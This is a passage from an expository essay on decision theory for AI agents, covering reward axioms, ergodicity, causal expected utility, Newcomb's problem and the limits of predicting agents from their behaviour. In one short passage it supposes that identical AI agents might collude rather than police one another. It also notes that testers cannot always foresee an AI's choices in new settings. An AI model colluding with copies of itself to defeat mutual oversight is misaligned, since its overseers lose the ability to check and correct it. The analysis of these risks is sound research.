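½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A

Here t·A is the delay followed by A, and ~ means that the agent is indifferent. Suppose A is the delivery of an urgent medicine, B is the delivery of a leaflet, and a coin decides which one the robot makes. The axiom requires the robot's owner not to care whether the delay comes before the medicine or before the leaflet. Most owners would care, and the general axiom allows for that:

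1/(1+γ)·(t·A) + γ/(1+γ)·B ~ 1/(1+γ)·(t·B) + γ/(1+γ)·A

γ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. The axiom now means that putting t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t). With γ = 0.9, the delay reduces the medicine's advantage over the leaflet by a tenth.

The formula for rewards follows in a few lines. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can give the empty history a utility of 0. We let A be any history h and B the empty history, take the expected utility of both sides, and multiply by 1 + γ(t). This leaves

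u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

If we call u(t) the reward r(t), we have

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, that any preferences of this form satisfy all five axioms.

Suppose the warehouse robot's rewards are −2 for driving to the shelf, −1 for picking up the box, 10 for delivering it and −2 for returning from an empty shelf, with γ = 0.9 throughout. We work backwards from the end of a successful trip:

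- Delivering is worth 10.
- Picking up and delivering is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.
- The whole trip is worth −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2.

A failed trip is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8. The expected utility of going is 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × (−3.8) = 3.4, so the robot should go if staying in the dock is worth 0.

The theorem makes the designer's task much simpler. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), which gave an earlier version, noted that a designer needs only two numbers for each possible step, instead of one for each possible history. Its extra axiom, memorylessness, requires that past events never change how the agent ranks its possible futures. Bowling and colleagues showed that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom with γ allowed to exceed 1.

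Many people's preferences are not memoryless in this sense. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter, for example, reverses its ranking of two payoffs when both are delayed by thirty days. No choice of r and γ can represent a user with such preferences.

### Goals that depend on the past

Some simple instructions also break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms in turn and shows a red or a green light in each. Its owner will accept any policy that shows different colours in the two rooms. Say the first room adds a to the robot's total reward for red and b for green, and the second adds c for red and d for green. The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

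This is a version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies. Another example is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward can express this instruction. If always going north and always going east are both optimal policies, then so is any policy that goes north from some squares and east from others. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

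Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the algorithm needs a description of the environment. A goal may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which could be a serious problem for a company that sells the same robot to a hundred warehouses.

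This is not an objection to expected utility over whole histories, because the owner of the patrol robot can give a utility of 1 to histories in which the colours in the two rooms differ and 0 to the rest. The only difficulty is that the right colour in the second room depends on the colour in the first, and the designer can fix that by adding one bit of memory to the state the reward depends on.

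Other goals need a running total. Suppose an agent first gets 0 or 1 point with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1, and its designer wants a total of exactly 1. An agent that remembers the first result can always reach that total, but one that doesn't will reach it only half the time, whatever it chooses. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add such a total, which they call stock, to the agent's state. Their methods cover goals such as keeping a total near a target or improving the average of the worst results. They trained a single agent to reach different specified scores in the video game Pong.

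The memory required varies a lot. A robot that must check twenty rooms once each, in any order, needs to remember which rooms it has checked, which could be any of about a million combinations. In the worst case, the state has to contain the whole history. The reward hypothesis is then true of any goal that satisfies the four older axioms, but it no longer makes the agent's problem easier.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a language for expressing preferences. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way. On this view, the patrol robot's goal makes sense, but Markov rewards cannot express it. A designer may still choose them because they suit efficient planning methods such as dynamic programming. Logical formulas and short programs that produce rewards are other languages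 for goals, with their own strengths and weaknesses.

### Goals that break the older axioms

More memory doesn't help with goals that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when a designer wants the highest average reward subject to a limit on some other average. Suppose a courier company allows its robots an average of at most one broken parcel a day. In a day, fast driving makes 10 deliveries and breaks 2 parcels, careful driving makes 6 and breaks 1, and idling delivers and breaks nothing. The company must prefer careful driving, since fast driving is over the limit. But if a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot idles, fast driving averages 5 deliveries and 1 breakage, while careful driving averages 3 deliveries and half a breakage. Both are now within the limit, so the company prefers fast driving. Mixing each option with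 the same third one, idling, has reversed the company's ranking, which violates the independence axiom.

It isn't clear that the company should keep this rule, because a limit on the average lets a robot drive recklessly on half its days as long as it does nothing on the others. But budgets often take this form. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have goals of this kind, since they must keep quantities such as temperature and acidity within survivable limits.

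They also argue that completeness fails in biology because nothing ranks organisms in different ecological niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. This argument is less convincing, because a grasshopper can have complete preferences over its own futures even if nothing ranks grasshoppers against grass.

Safety rules can conflict with continuity. If a robot loses M points for injuring someone, then however large M is, some chance of injury is small enough for the robot to accept in order to save ten minutes. A designer who wants to rule this out can make an injury infinitely bad. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that this requires a reward with two parts, one for safety and one for everything else. The agent compares policies on safety first and looks at the second part only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter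 and then by their second. The formula for histories keeps its shape:

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

where e is the first event, τ is the rest of the history, u and r are now lists of numbers, and Γ is a matrix that never lets a lower priority affect a higher one.

Such lexicographic preferences satisfy the other three axioms, and Shakerinava and colleagues show that their optimal policies keep many convenient properties that optimal policies under a limit on an average lack. But exact ties are rare outside toy examples. If a robot estimates the risk of injury at 1.001 in a million on one route and 1 in a million on another, it must take the second route, even if that adds an hour. It may never leave its dock, whereas a useful delivery robot has to accept some risk, like the people who cross a street for $10. A designer could treat small differences in risk as ties, but would then have to decide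 how small, which brings back the trade-off that the infinite penalty was meant to avoid.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, goes further and proves that rewards with several parts can pick out every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power requires breaking at least one axiom.

### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in practice

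The physicist Ole Peters makes a more basic objection, that expected utility averages over the wrong thing. Suppose a gambler bets everything on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler with equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round.

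After two rounds, a gambler who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal chances. The average is $110.25, but three gamblers in four have lost money. The gap widens with time, and it depends on how much of their wealth the gambler stakes in each round:

| Share of wealth staked | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | $1,181 | $100 |
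| 100% | $13,150 | $0.52 |

If gamblers bet all their money every round, about 14% of them are ahead after 100 rounds. More than half of the $13,150 average comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 attempts.

A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel runs equals the average over time in a single long run. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) argues that a decision-maker has no access to the parallel runs, so should judge a gamble by how wealth grows over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) sums up the objection as "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Someone whose utility equals their wealth will accept the bet every time and almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

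The standard reply is that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to equal wealth. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed using its logarithm. The expected change in log wealth from staking everything is

½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 = −0.053,

so a gambler with this utility rejects the bet. If they may choose their stake, they stake a quarter of their wealth, which is also the share that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Peters and Adamou accept the equivalence. They show that a utility function exists for a broad class of ways in which wealth can change, such that maximising its expected value also maximises long-run growth. It is the logarithm when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and wealth itself when they are fixed amounts.

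The source of the utility function remains in dispute. Peters and Adamou hold that a person's circumstances determine it, whereas economists usually treat it as a matter of taste. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the two views on a choice between shares and a safe asset. Wealth grows fastest when an investor puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of it into shares, where μ − r is the average extra return on shares and σ is their volatility. Expected utility theory with a standard family of utility functions divides this fraction by the investor's risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With an extra return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts everything into shares, but an investor with a risk aversion of 2 would want only half in shares. A pension program that followed the growth rule would give this investor twice the exposure they want.

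Toda also observes that growth maximisation cannot tell someone how much to spend in youth, middle age and retirement, because money grows fastest if its owner never spends any. Toda's charge of pseudoscience is harder to accept, because the theory predicts that people will become more cautious when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and this can be tested. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports an experiment that found such a change, with risk aversion close to the values that maximise growth. Other economists have criticised the experiment, but a single fixed utility function for wealth would not predict the result.

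### Agents that run only once

Designers of AI systems face the same problem when they care about how one machine performs over its lifetime. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point for each unit of time. A direct route takes 10 units but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 units. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed.

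This example is a weaker argument against expected value than the coin toss, because expected utility gives the right answer once the outcome covers enough trips. The direct route looks better only if the designer scores one trip at a time. Over a whole history of trips, the direct route's expected total can never exceed about 8,910 points, and the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 trips or more.

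The long-run average can even fail to distinguish the safe route from the dangerous one. Suppose the safe route also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the robot. Either route then eventually destroys it, so its average reward over unlimited time is zero on both. The expected total is still much higher on the safe route, at about 800,000 points compared with 8,910.

In the coin toss, a longer horizon doesn't help, because staking everything maximises expected wealth over any number of rounds. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained on the game with the widely used algorithm proximal policy optimisation staked less than everything but still lost money over time. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises reward per step over an unlimited run, doesn't solve the problem either, because it also takes an expectation across runs.

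They review three remedies:

- Transform the returns. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), a team that included Baumann and Peters estimated a suitable transformation from data and rewarded the agent for changes in the transformed return.
- Add growth to the objective. The method in *Beyond expected value* (2025) estimates the growth rate from individual runs and gives it a weight alongside the usual expected reward.
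- Make the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode, so that it learns from the long-run consequences.

All three improved on standard training in the coin toss. Transforming the returns stays within expected utility theory. For this bet the ideal transformation is the logarithm, and an agent that is rewarded with the change in log wealth at each step maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth. The recent work adds a way to find a suitable utility function when the designer doesn't know how rewards accumulate. Researchers have so far tried these methods only in simple environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. The learned transformation depends only on the return so far, but in a more complex task it might need to vary with the agent's situation.

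Unlike a human gambler, a software agent can be run as many copies. Peters and Adamou accept that an average across parallel runs is meaningful when the participants pool their results. Suppose several agents stake everything on separate coins and share their money equally after every round. Two agents still lose about 0.2% a round in the long run, but three gain about 1.6%, and a very large group gains nearly the full 5%. A bet that can ruin a trading agent with its own account can therefore be worth taking when a thousand copies share one.

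## Inferring an agent's causal beliefs from its choices

Expected utility theory can accommodate causal structure, which Horton treats as a reason to replace the theory. The barometer example confirms that an agent needs causal knowledge, and several theorems build causal structure into expected utility theory. An observer can also use these theorems to infer an agent's causal beliefs from its choices.

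Suppose a program manages a building with a boiler and one room. The program runs the boiler to warm the room, but when it prefers the boiler off, it never opens a window to try to switch the boiler off by cooling the room. It behaves as if it believes that the boiler heats the room and that the room has no effect on the boiler.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the program might value a running boiler for its own sake. A better test is to offer it something extra. If the boiler is on and the program is indifferent to whether someone also makes sure that the room is warm, it presumably expects the room to be warm anyway. Now suppose the boiler is off and someone warms the room with a portable heater. If the program is indifferent to a guarantee that the boiler stays off, but not to having it switched on, it presumably believes that warming the room leaves the boiler off.

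### Preferences over interventions

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, formalised this test as a theorem. Their agent ranks actions, the simplest of which are interventions on one or more variables. The rest have the form "if φ then A else B", where φ is a statement about the variables and A and B are actions, as in "if it is cold outside then turn on the boiler, else do nothing". Variables the agent cannot set, such as the temperature outside, make up the context.

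The agent must be able to rank all these actions consistently, and its ranking must satisfy five axioms:

- Cancellation: in the simplest case, if the agent prefers "if φ then A else C" to "if φ then B else C", it keeps that preference when D replaces C in both.
- Model uniqueness: the agent may be unsure of the context, but not of the equations that link the variables.
- Definiteness: after any intervention, each remaining variable has a value that passes the indifference test, meaning that the agent doesn't care whether someone also sets the variable to that value.
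- Centredness: setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: there are no loops, so if the boiler affects the room, the room doesn't affect the boiler.

The cancellation axiom plays the same role as the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the Allais choices violate both for the same reason. The other four axioms concern causation.

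Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a structural causal model, a probability for each context and a utility for each outcome such that the agent ranks every action A by

EU(A) = the sum over all contexts c of P(c) × u(the outcome of A in context c).

In the causal model, the room is warm if the weather is mild or the boiler is on. Suppose it is cold outside with probability 0.6 and mild otherwise, a warm room is worth 10, and running the boiler costs 4. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and always turning on the boiler has an expected value of 10 − 4 = 6. Turning it on only when it is cold has the highest expected value, 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, so the program does that.

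Halpern and Piermont point out that contexts here correspond to Savage's states, and actions to his acts. The framework adds equations that determine which outcome each action produces. An agent can therefore both maximise expected utility and reason causally.

An observer who knows all the agent's preferences can't always recover its equations. Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique if preferences satisfy a stronger form of definiteness, in which exactly one value of each remaining variable passes the indifference test. The building program meets this condition because its preferences always depend on both warmth and fuel. Suppose the boiler also has an indicator light that doesn't affect the program's preferences. The program's choices then fit both a model in which the boiler controls the light and one in which it doesn't.

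They state that uniqueness also requires the stronger condition, but this seems too strict. If fuel were free, the program's preferences would depend only on the room. Once the room was warm, it would be indifferent about the boiler, so the condition would fail. Its choices would still show that the boiler heats the room, and since the model allows no loops, the room could not affect the boiler.

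The number of questions makes this difficult in practice. With ten two-valued variables, an intervention can set each variable to either value or leave it alone, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions even before adding "if" clauses. Some are also hard to carry out, such as keeping a room cold while its boiler runs at full power. The theory describes what complete preferences would reveal, but it is not yet a practical method for questioning a real system.

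### Graphs, bets and unknown mechanisms

Schenone's *Causality* (2017) stays closer to Savage. The agent first chooses a policy that fixes some variables, then bets money on the rest, which are left to nature. These bets reveal its beliefs about those variables. The agent believes that education causes earnings if its beliefs about earnings differ between two policies that fix education at different levels and everything else at the same level.

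In Schenone's example, Alex, an analyst, can bet that Kane will earn more than $100,000 a year. If Alex learns that Kane earned a degree through his own choice and ability, the degree is evidence of talent as well as a possible cause of higher pay. If Alex forces Kane to take the degree, it is no longer evidence of talent. Alex may therefore accept the bet in the first situation and refuse it in the second.

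Schenone's axioms guarantee a unique causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. This graph contains less information than Halpern and Piermont's equations, which also specify how each variable responds to its causes. Halpern and Piermont offer a way to test whether an observed agent has a coherent causal model, whereas Schenone's decision-maker is an analyst's statistical model and the axioms are rules for building it. Schenone considers it irrelevant whether people obey them.

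Often an agent doesn't know the equations or the graph. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, cover both cases. If the agent knows the causal model, it picks the action a with the highest sum of P(c | do(a)) × u(c) over all consequences c. They credit this result to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and present it as a causal version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If the agent doesn't know the model, it calculates that sum under every model g that it thinks possible and averages the results:

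EU(a) = the sum over all models g of P(g) × EU(a under g)

Suppose it is cold outside and the building program is only 70% sure that the boiler's pipes reach the room. Turning on the boiler has an expected utility of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the program still turns it on.

Averaging over models relaxes Halpern and Piermont's requirement that the agent be certain of the equations, though within their theory a modeller could sometimes treat "the pipes reach the room" as part of the context. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) goes further by modelling an agent that intervenes in every period, sees part of the result and revises its beliefs about the equations. The building program could learn about its pipes this way after one cold morning.

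A coherent causal model can also be wrong, and the preferences of an agent who holds it could still satisfy every axiom. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, give the example of a voter who sees interest rates and prices rising together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is fighting.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

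Not everyone agrees that an agent should use P(outcome | do(act)). Evidential decision theory uses P(outcome | act) instead, so it ranks an act by how good the agent would expect the outcome to be on learning that it had done the act. Causal decision theory ranks an act by its effects:

Evidential value of a = the sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × u(o)

Causal value of a = the sum over outcomes o of P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

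Evidential theorists don't have to recommend pushing up a barometer needle to get good weather, because someone who knows they moved the needle learns nothing about the weather from it. Their advice differs from that of causal theorists when an agent's choice remains evidence of something the choice can't affect.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, as described in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right in 99% of previous cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

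If the 99% applies to both choices, the evidential calculation is

- opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so an evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent reasons that the money is already in place. If the million is there with probability q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. It therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.

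Philosophers have argued about this since 1969. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, argues that the dispute persists partly because people claim one theory does better without defining "better". Sjölander measures a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker made everyone follow it, for instance through education. The model is a set of structural equations in which an agent's decision theory is a variable, so the policy-maker can intervene on it.

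Let p be the chance that the predictor expects an agent to take both boxes. If the policy-maker instils causal decision theory, agents take both boxes and average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. If the policy-maker instils evidential decision theory, and the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, they average (1 − p) × $1,000,000. But p may differ between the two cases. Causal decision theory does better only if instilling it raises p by less than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points, compared with evidential decision theory.

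The answer depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it uses age, sex and education, and these influence which theory people follow. It could be very accurate, but teaching someone a new theory wouldn't change its prediction, so causal agents would earn $1,000 more than evidential agents. If it instead reads brain activity that the theory shapes, evidential agents are likely to earn far more. Sjölander also proves that causal decision theory never does worse than evidential decision theory when the agents' models are correct and their theory affects their payoff only through what they do.

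This clarifies the dispute but doesn't end it. A causal theorist can agree that someone would be better off becoming an evidential agent before the prediction, and still hold that someone already facing the boxes should take both. Sjölander's measure evaluates ways of making people into decision-makers, and the two sides have always disagreed partly about whether that is the right thing to evaluate. Halpern and Piermont's theorem can't settle the dispute either, because their agents choose among interventions from the start.

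Unlike most people, the designer of an AI system can choose how an agent will decide before anyone predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can copy or inspect a program's code, so AI systems may often face problems like Newcomb's. For example, two identical programs might play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A causal agent defects, while an evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate too. Some proposals would keep AI systems honest by having them police one another, but evidential agents might collude instead.

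The theories also need different data. A designer can estimate evidential values by watching what happens to similar agents. Estimating causal values generally requires an experiment that assigns acts at random, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignment.

### Why robust agents learn causal models

Engineers train most AI systems instead of giving them axioms to follow, and nothing guarantees that a trained system will rank actions consistently. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) therefore start from how well an agent performs. They prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

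For example, an observer could extract such a model from a diagnostic program that labels patients "infected" or "clear" and scores 1 for each correct answer. In a ward where everyone has taken an antibiotic, 20% are still infected, so the program answers "clear". The observer then describes to it hypothetical wards in which a share s of the patients caught the infection after treatment and the rest are like those in the first ward. The infection rate in these wards is s + 0.2(1 − s), which passes 50% when s reaches 0.375. If the program makes the best decision in every ward, it switches to "infected" at that point. The observer can then solve 0.375 + p(1 − 0.375) = 0.5 for p, the infection rate in the first ward, and recover the 20%.

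The observer can do the same for wards without the antibiotic. If the infection rate there is 60% and the observer mixes in cured patients, the program switches when they make up a sixth of the ward, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. From the two switching points, the observer can work out that the antibiotic lowers the infection rate by 40 percentage points. A program that had only learned that people on antibiotics tend to be ill would switch in the wrong places and lose points.

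Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision tasks of this type, the best decisions under all such mixtures reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's expected utility is slightly below the maximum, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after a change.

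The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent must cope with every mixture of "local" changes, which set or shift a variable without reference to the others.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This is true of diagnosing an infection but not of treating one.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version that drops the last assumption and so covers robots that move objects and most other agents that act on the world.

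"Learned" here means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The same would be true of an enormous table listing the right answer for every ward, so an engineer won't necessarily find a causal graph inside the network. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. If the training data can't distinguish two causal structures that call for different decisions, no agent can learn from those data alone which is right.

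The result supports Horton's view that capable AI needs causal knowledge, but it doesn't count against expected utility, which Richens and Everitt use to measure how well the agent decides.

A related theorem covers tasks with many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can estimate from its choices the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

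√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A warehouse robot might find its box with probability 0.8. The method estimates this probability by giving the robot either-or goals, such as "find the box on at most 75 of 100 trips, or on more than 75", and observing which option it commits to. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.06. No such estimate is possible for an agent whose goals concern only the next state, so that agent may not have learned the probability.

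The same formula allows large relative errors for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error can be nearly 5 in 1,000, so a highly competent robot need not have an accurate estimate of that probability. The theorem also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it does not apply to the delivery robot, which a crowd might destroy.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the requirements further. The agent needs to do well only on average across a set of test goals, and it may randomise its choices. To do well when it sees only part of its environment, it must still distinguish in memory between situations that call for different predictions. However, Nayebi shows that even perfect performance on these tests generally leaves counterfactuals undetermined, which is a problem when a utility depends on them, as some measures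 of harm do.

### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Safety testers usually observe an agent in one setting and want to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much they can infer. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the original setting.

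Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the original setting, 40% of patients have high blood pressure, and the results are as follows:

| Share of all patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| High blood pressure, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
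| Lower blood pressure, good outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Lower blood pressure, bad outcome | 40% | 40% |

Treatment B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI chooses B. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at the high value. B may not be the better treatment for them, even though it worked for everyone who already had high blood pressure. Those who already had it may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness, and nobody has seen what happens when a drug gives high blood pressure to the other 60% of patients.

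Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both reproduce the table exactly. In the new setting, one predicts success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, so an AI with this model would choose B. The other predicts 80% for A and 40% for B, so an AI with that model would choose A. The hospital can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model the AI has.

The data do narrow the range of possible success rates. With B, the rate must be at least 40% because of the patients with naturally high blood pressure, and the other patients could raise it to 100%. With A, the range is 20% to 80%. The AI could believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better. If 90% of patients naturally had high blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the range would be 90% to 100% for B and 45% to 55% for A. The hospital could then be sure that the AI would choose B.

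In general, testers can rule out a decision only when its best possible result is worse than another decision's worst possible result. This is more likely when the new condition was already common in the original setting, or when they test the AI in several settings. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, testers cannot rule out any decision from its past behaviour. Similarly, if fairness depends on counterfactuals, an observer could never establish from the AI's behaviour that it considers its treatment of groups unfair, or even that it considers it nearly fair.

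These limits don't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes that the observer knows the agent's decisions under every mixture of changes. A tester who has seen only one hospital has far less information. The limits may also be optimistic, because they assume that the tester knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has learned to pursue some other measure of health, the tester can learn nothing about the new setting from its past choices without knowing how that measure relates to the intended one.

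### Feedback loops and inconsistent choices

A thermostat would put the building program outside Halpern and Piermont's theorem, because the boiler would warm the room and the warm room would then switch off the boiler, forming a causal loop. Ambuehl and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to treat each variable at each time as a separate variable. This removes the loop, because the boiler at 9:00 affects the room at 9:10, which affects the boiler at 9:20.

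The remedy makes the model larger, since a day in ten-minute steps needs 144 variables, and the number of possible interventions grows accordingly. It also makes the problem dynamic, while Halpern and Piermont cover only single-step decisions. Their agent can check the weather before it acts, but it can't turn on the boiler, see whether the room warms up and then decide what to do next. They leave such sequences to future work.

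Inconsistent choices are harder to deal with. Someone who makes the Allais choices violates the cancellation axiom, so no combination of causal model, probability and utility can represent all their preferences. An observer relying on the full theorem therefore couldn't attribute any causal model to them, even though they may understand that boilers heat rooms and only weigh probabilities oddly. The simple indifference test can still reveal such a person's causal belief if they know the weather and the state of the boiler, because the test then involves no gambles.

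Richens and colleagues note that current AI agents don't satisfy the rationality axioms either, so their theorem assumes only competence. Bellot and colleagues do assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but they also consider an agent that does so only roughly and may overlook small differences. A tester can then rule out a decision only if another is better by more than some margin. If 90% of the hospital's original patients had naturally had high blood pressure, for example, B's guaranteed advantage would be only 35 percentage points. With a margin of 40 points, the hospital could no longer be sure that the AI would choose B.

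## Deciding whom to treat by risk, effect or harm

The hospital's medical AI had to pick one of two treatments. Many other systems have to divide a limited amount of help among people who could all use it. Hospitals do this with follow-up care, colleges with reminders and governments with job training. They usually train a model to predict who is most likely to have a bad outcome, and help those people first. But a prediction of what will happen to someone without help doesn't measure how much the help would change that outcome.

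Suppose a nurse has time to telephone two of four patients after they leave hospital:

| Patient | Risk of readmission without calls | Risk with calls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Ben | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Chloe | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Dev | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

A nurse who ranks the patients by risk calls Ana and Ben and prevents an expected 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 readmissions. Ranking them by the reduction in risk leads the nurse to call Chloe and Dev instead, which prevents an expected 0.25. Under expected utility theory, the second ranking is better if every readmission is equally bad, because the value of a call is the difference between what happens with it and without it.

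The reductions are treatment effects. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with help and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it. The conditional average treatment effect is the average difference among people with characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without help. But if help is assigned at random, the helped and unhelped people with characteristics x are alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes gives τ(x).

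When x includes many characteristics, few people share the same x, so researchers need a model to estimate the effect. The S-learner in Horton's recipe uses one model to predict outcomes both with and without help, while a T-learner trains one model on the people who got help and another on those who didn't. A causal forest grows thousands of decision trees, each dividing people into groups whose effects differ as much as possible. To estimate the effect for a new person, it compares helped and unhelped people who often landed in the same group as that person.

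### Hospital readmissions

*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) used a causal forest to study a programme at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death within 30 days was at least 25% got follow-up calls and help booking a doctor's appointment. The researchers had records of about 1.5 million hospital stays from before and after the programme began. They also had risk scores for the earlier patients, so they could compare patients of similar risk who did and didn't get the calls.

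The estimated effect was largest for patients with a risk of about 15% to 35%, and it shrank towards zero at higher risks. Patients below the 25% threshold got no calls, although they accounted for 63% of all readmissions. Marafino and colleagues then projected what would happen in a year if the hospitals chose patients by estimated effect instead, taking the top share within each band of risk:

| Who gets the programme | Patients in the programme | Readmissions prevented |
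|---|---|---|
| Risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,246 |
| Top 10% by effect | 18,993 | 1,461 |
| Top 20% by effect | 39,648 | 2,478 |
| Top 50% by effect | 102,534 | 4,458 |

With the same number of places, choosing by effect prevents about twice as many readmissions. The "nearly four times" in the paper's abstract compares the last row with the first, and the last row requires about 2.5 times as many places.

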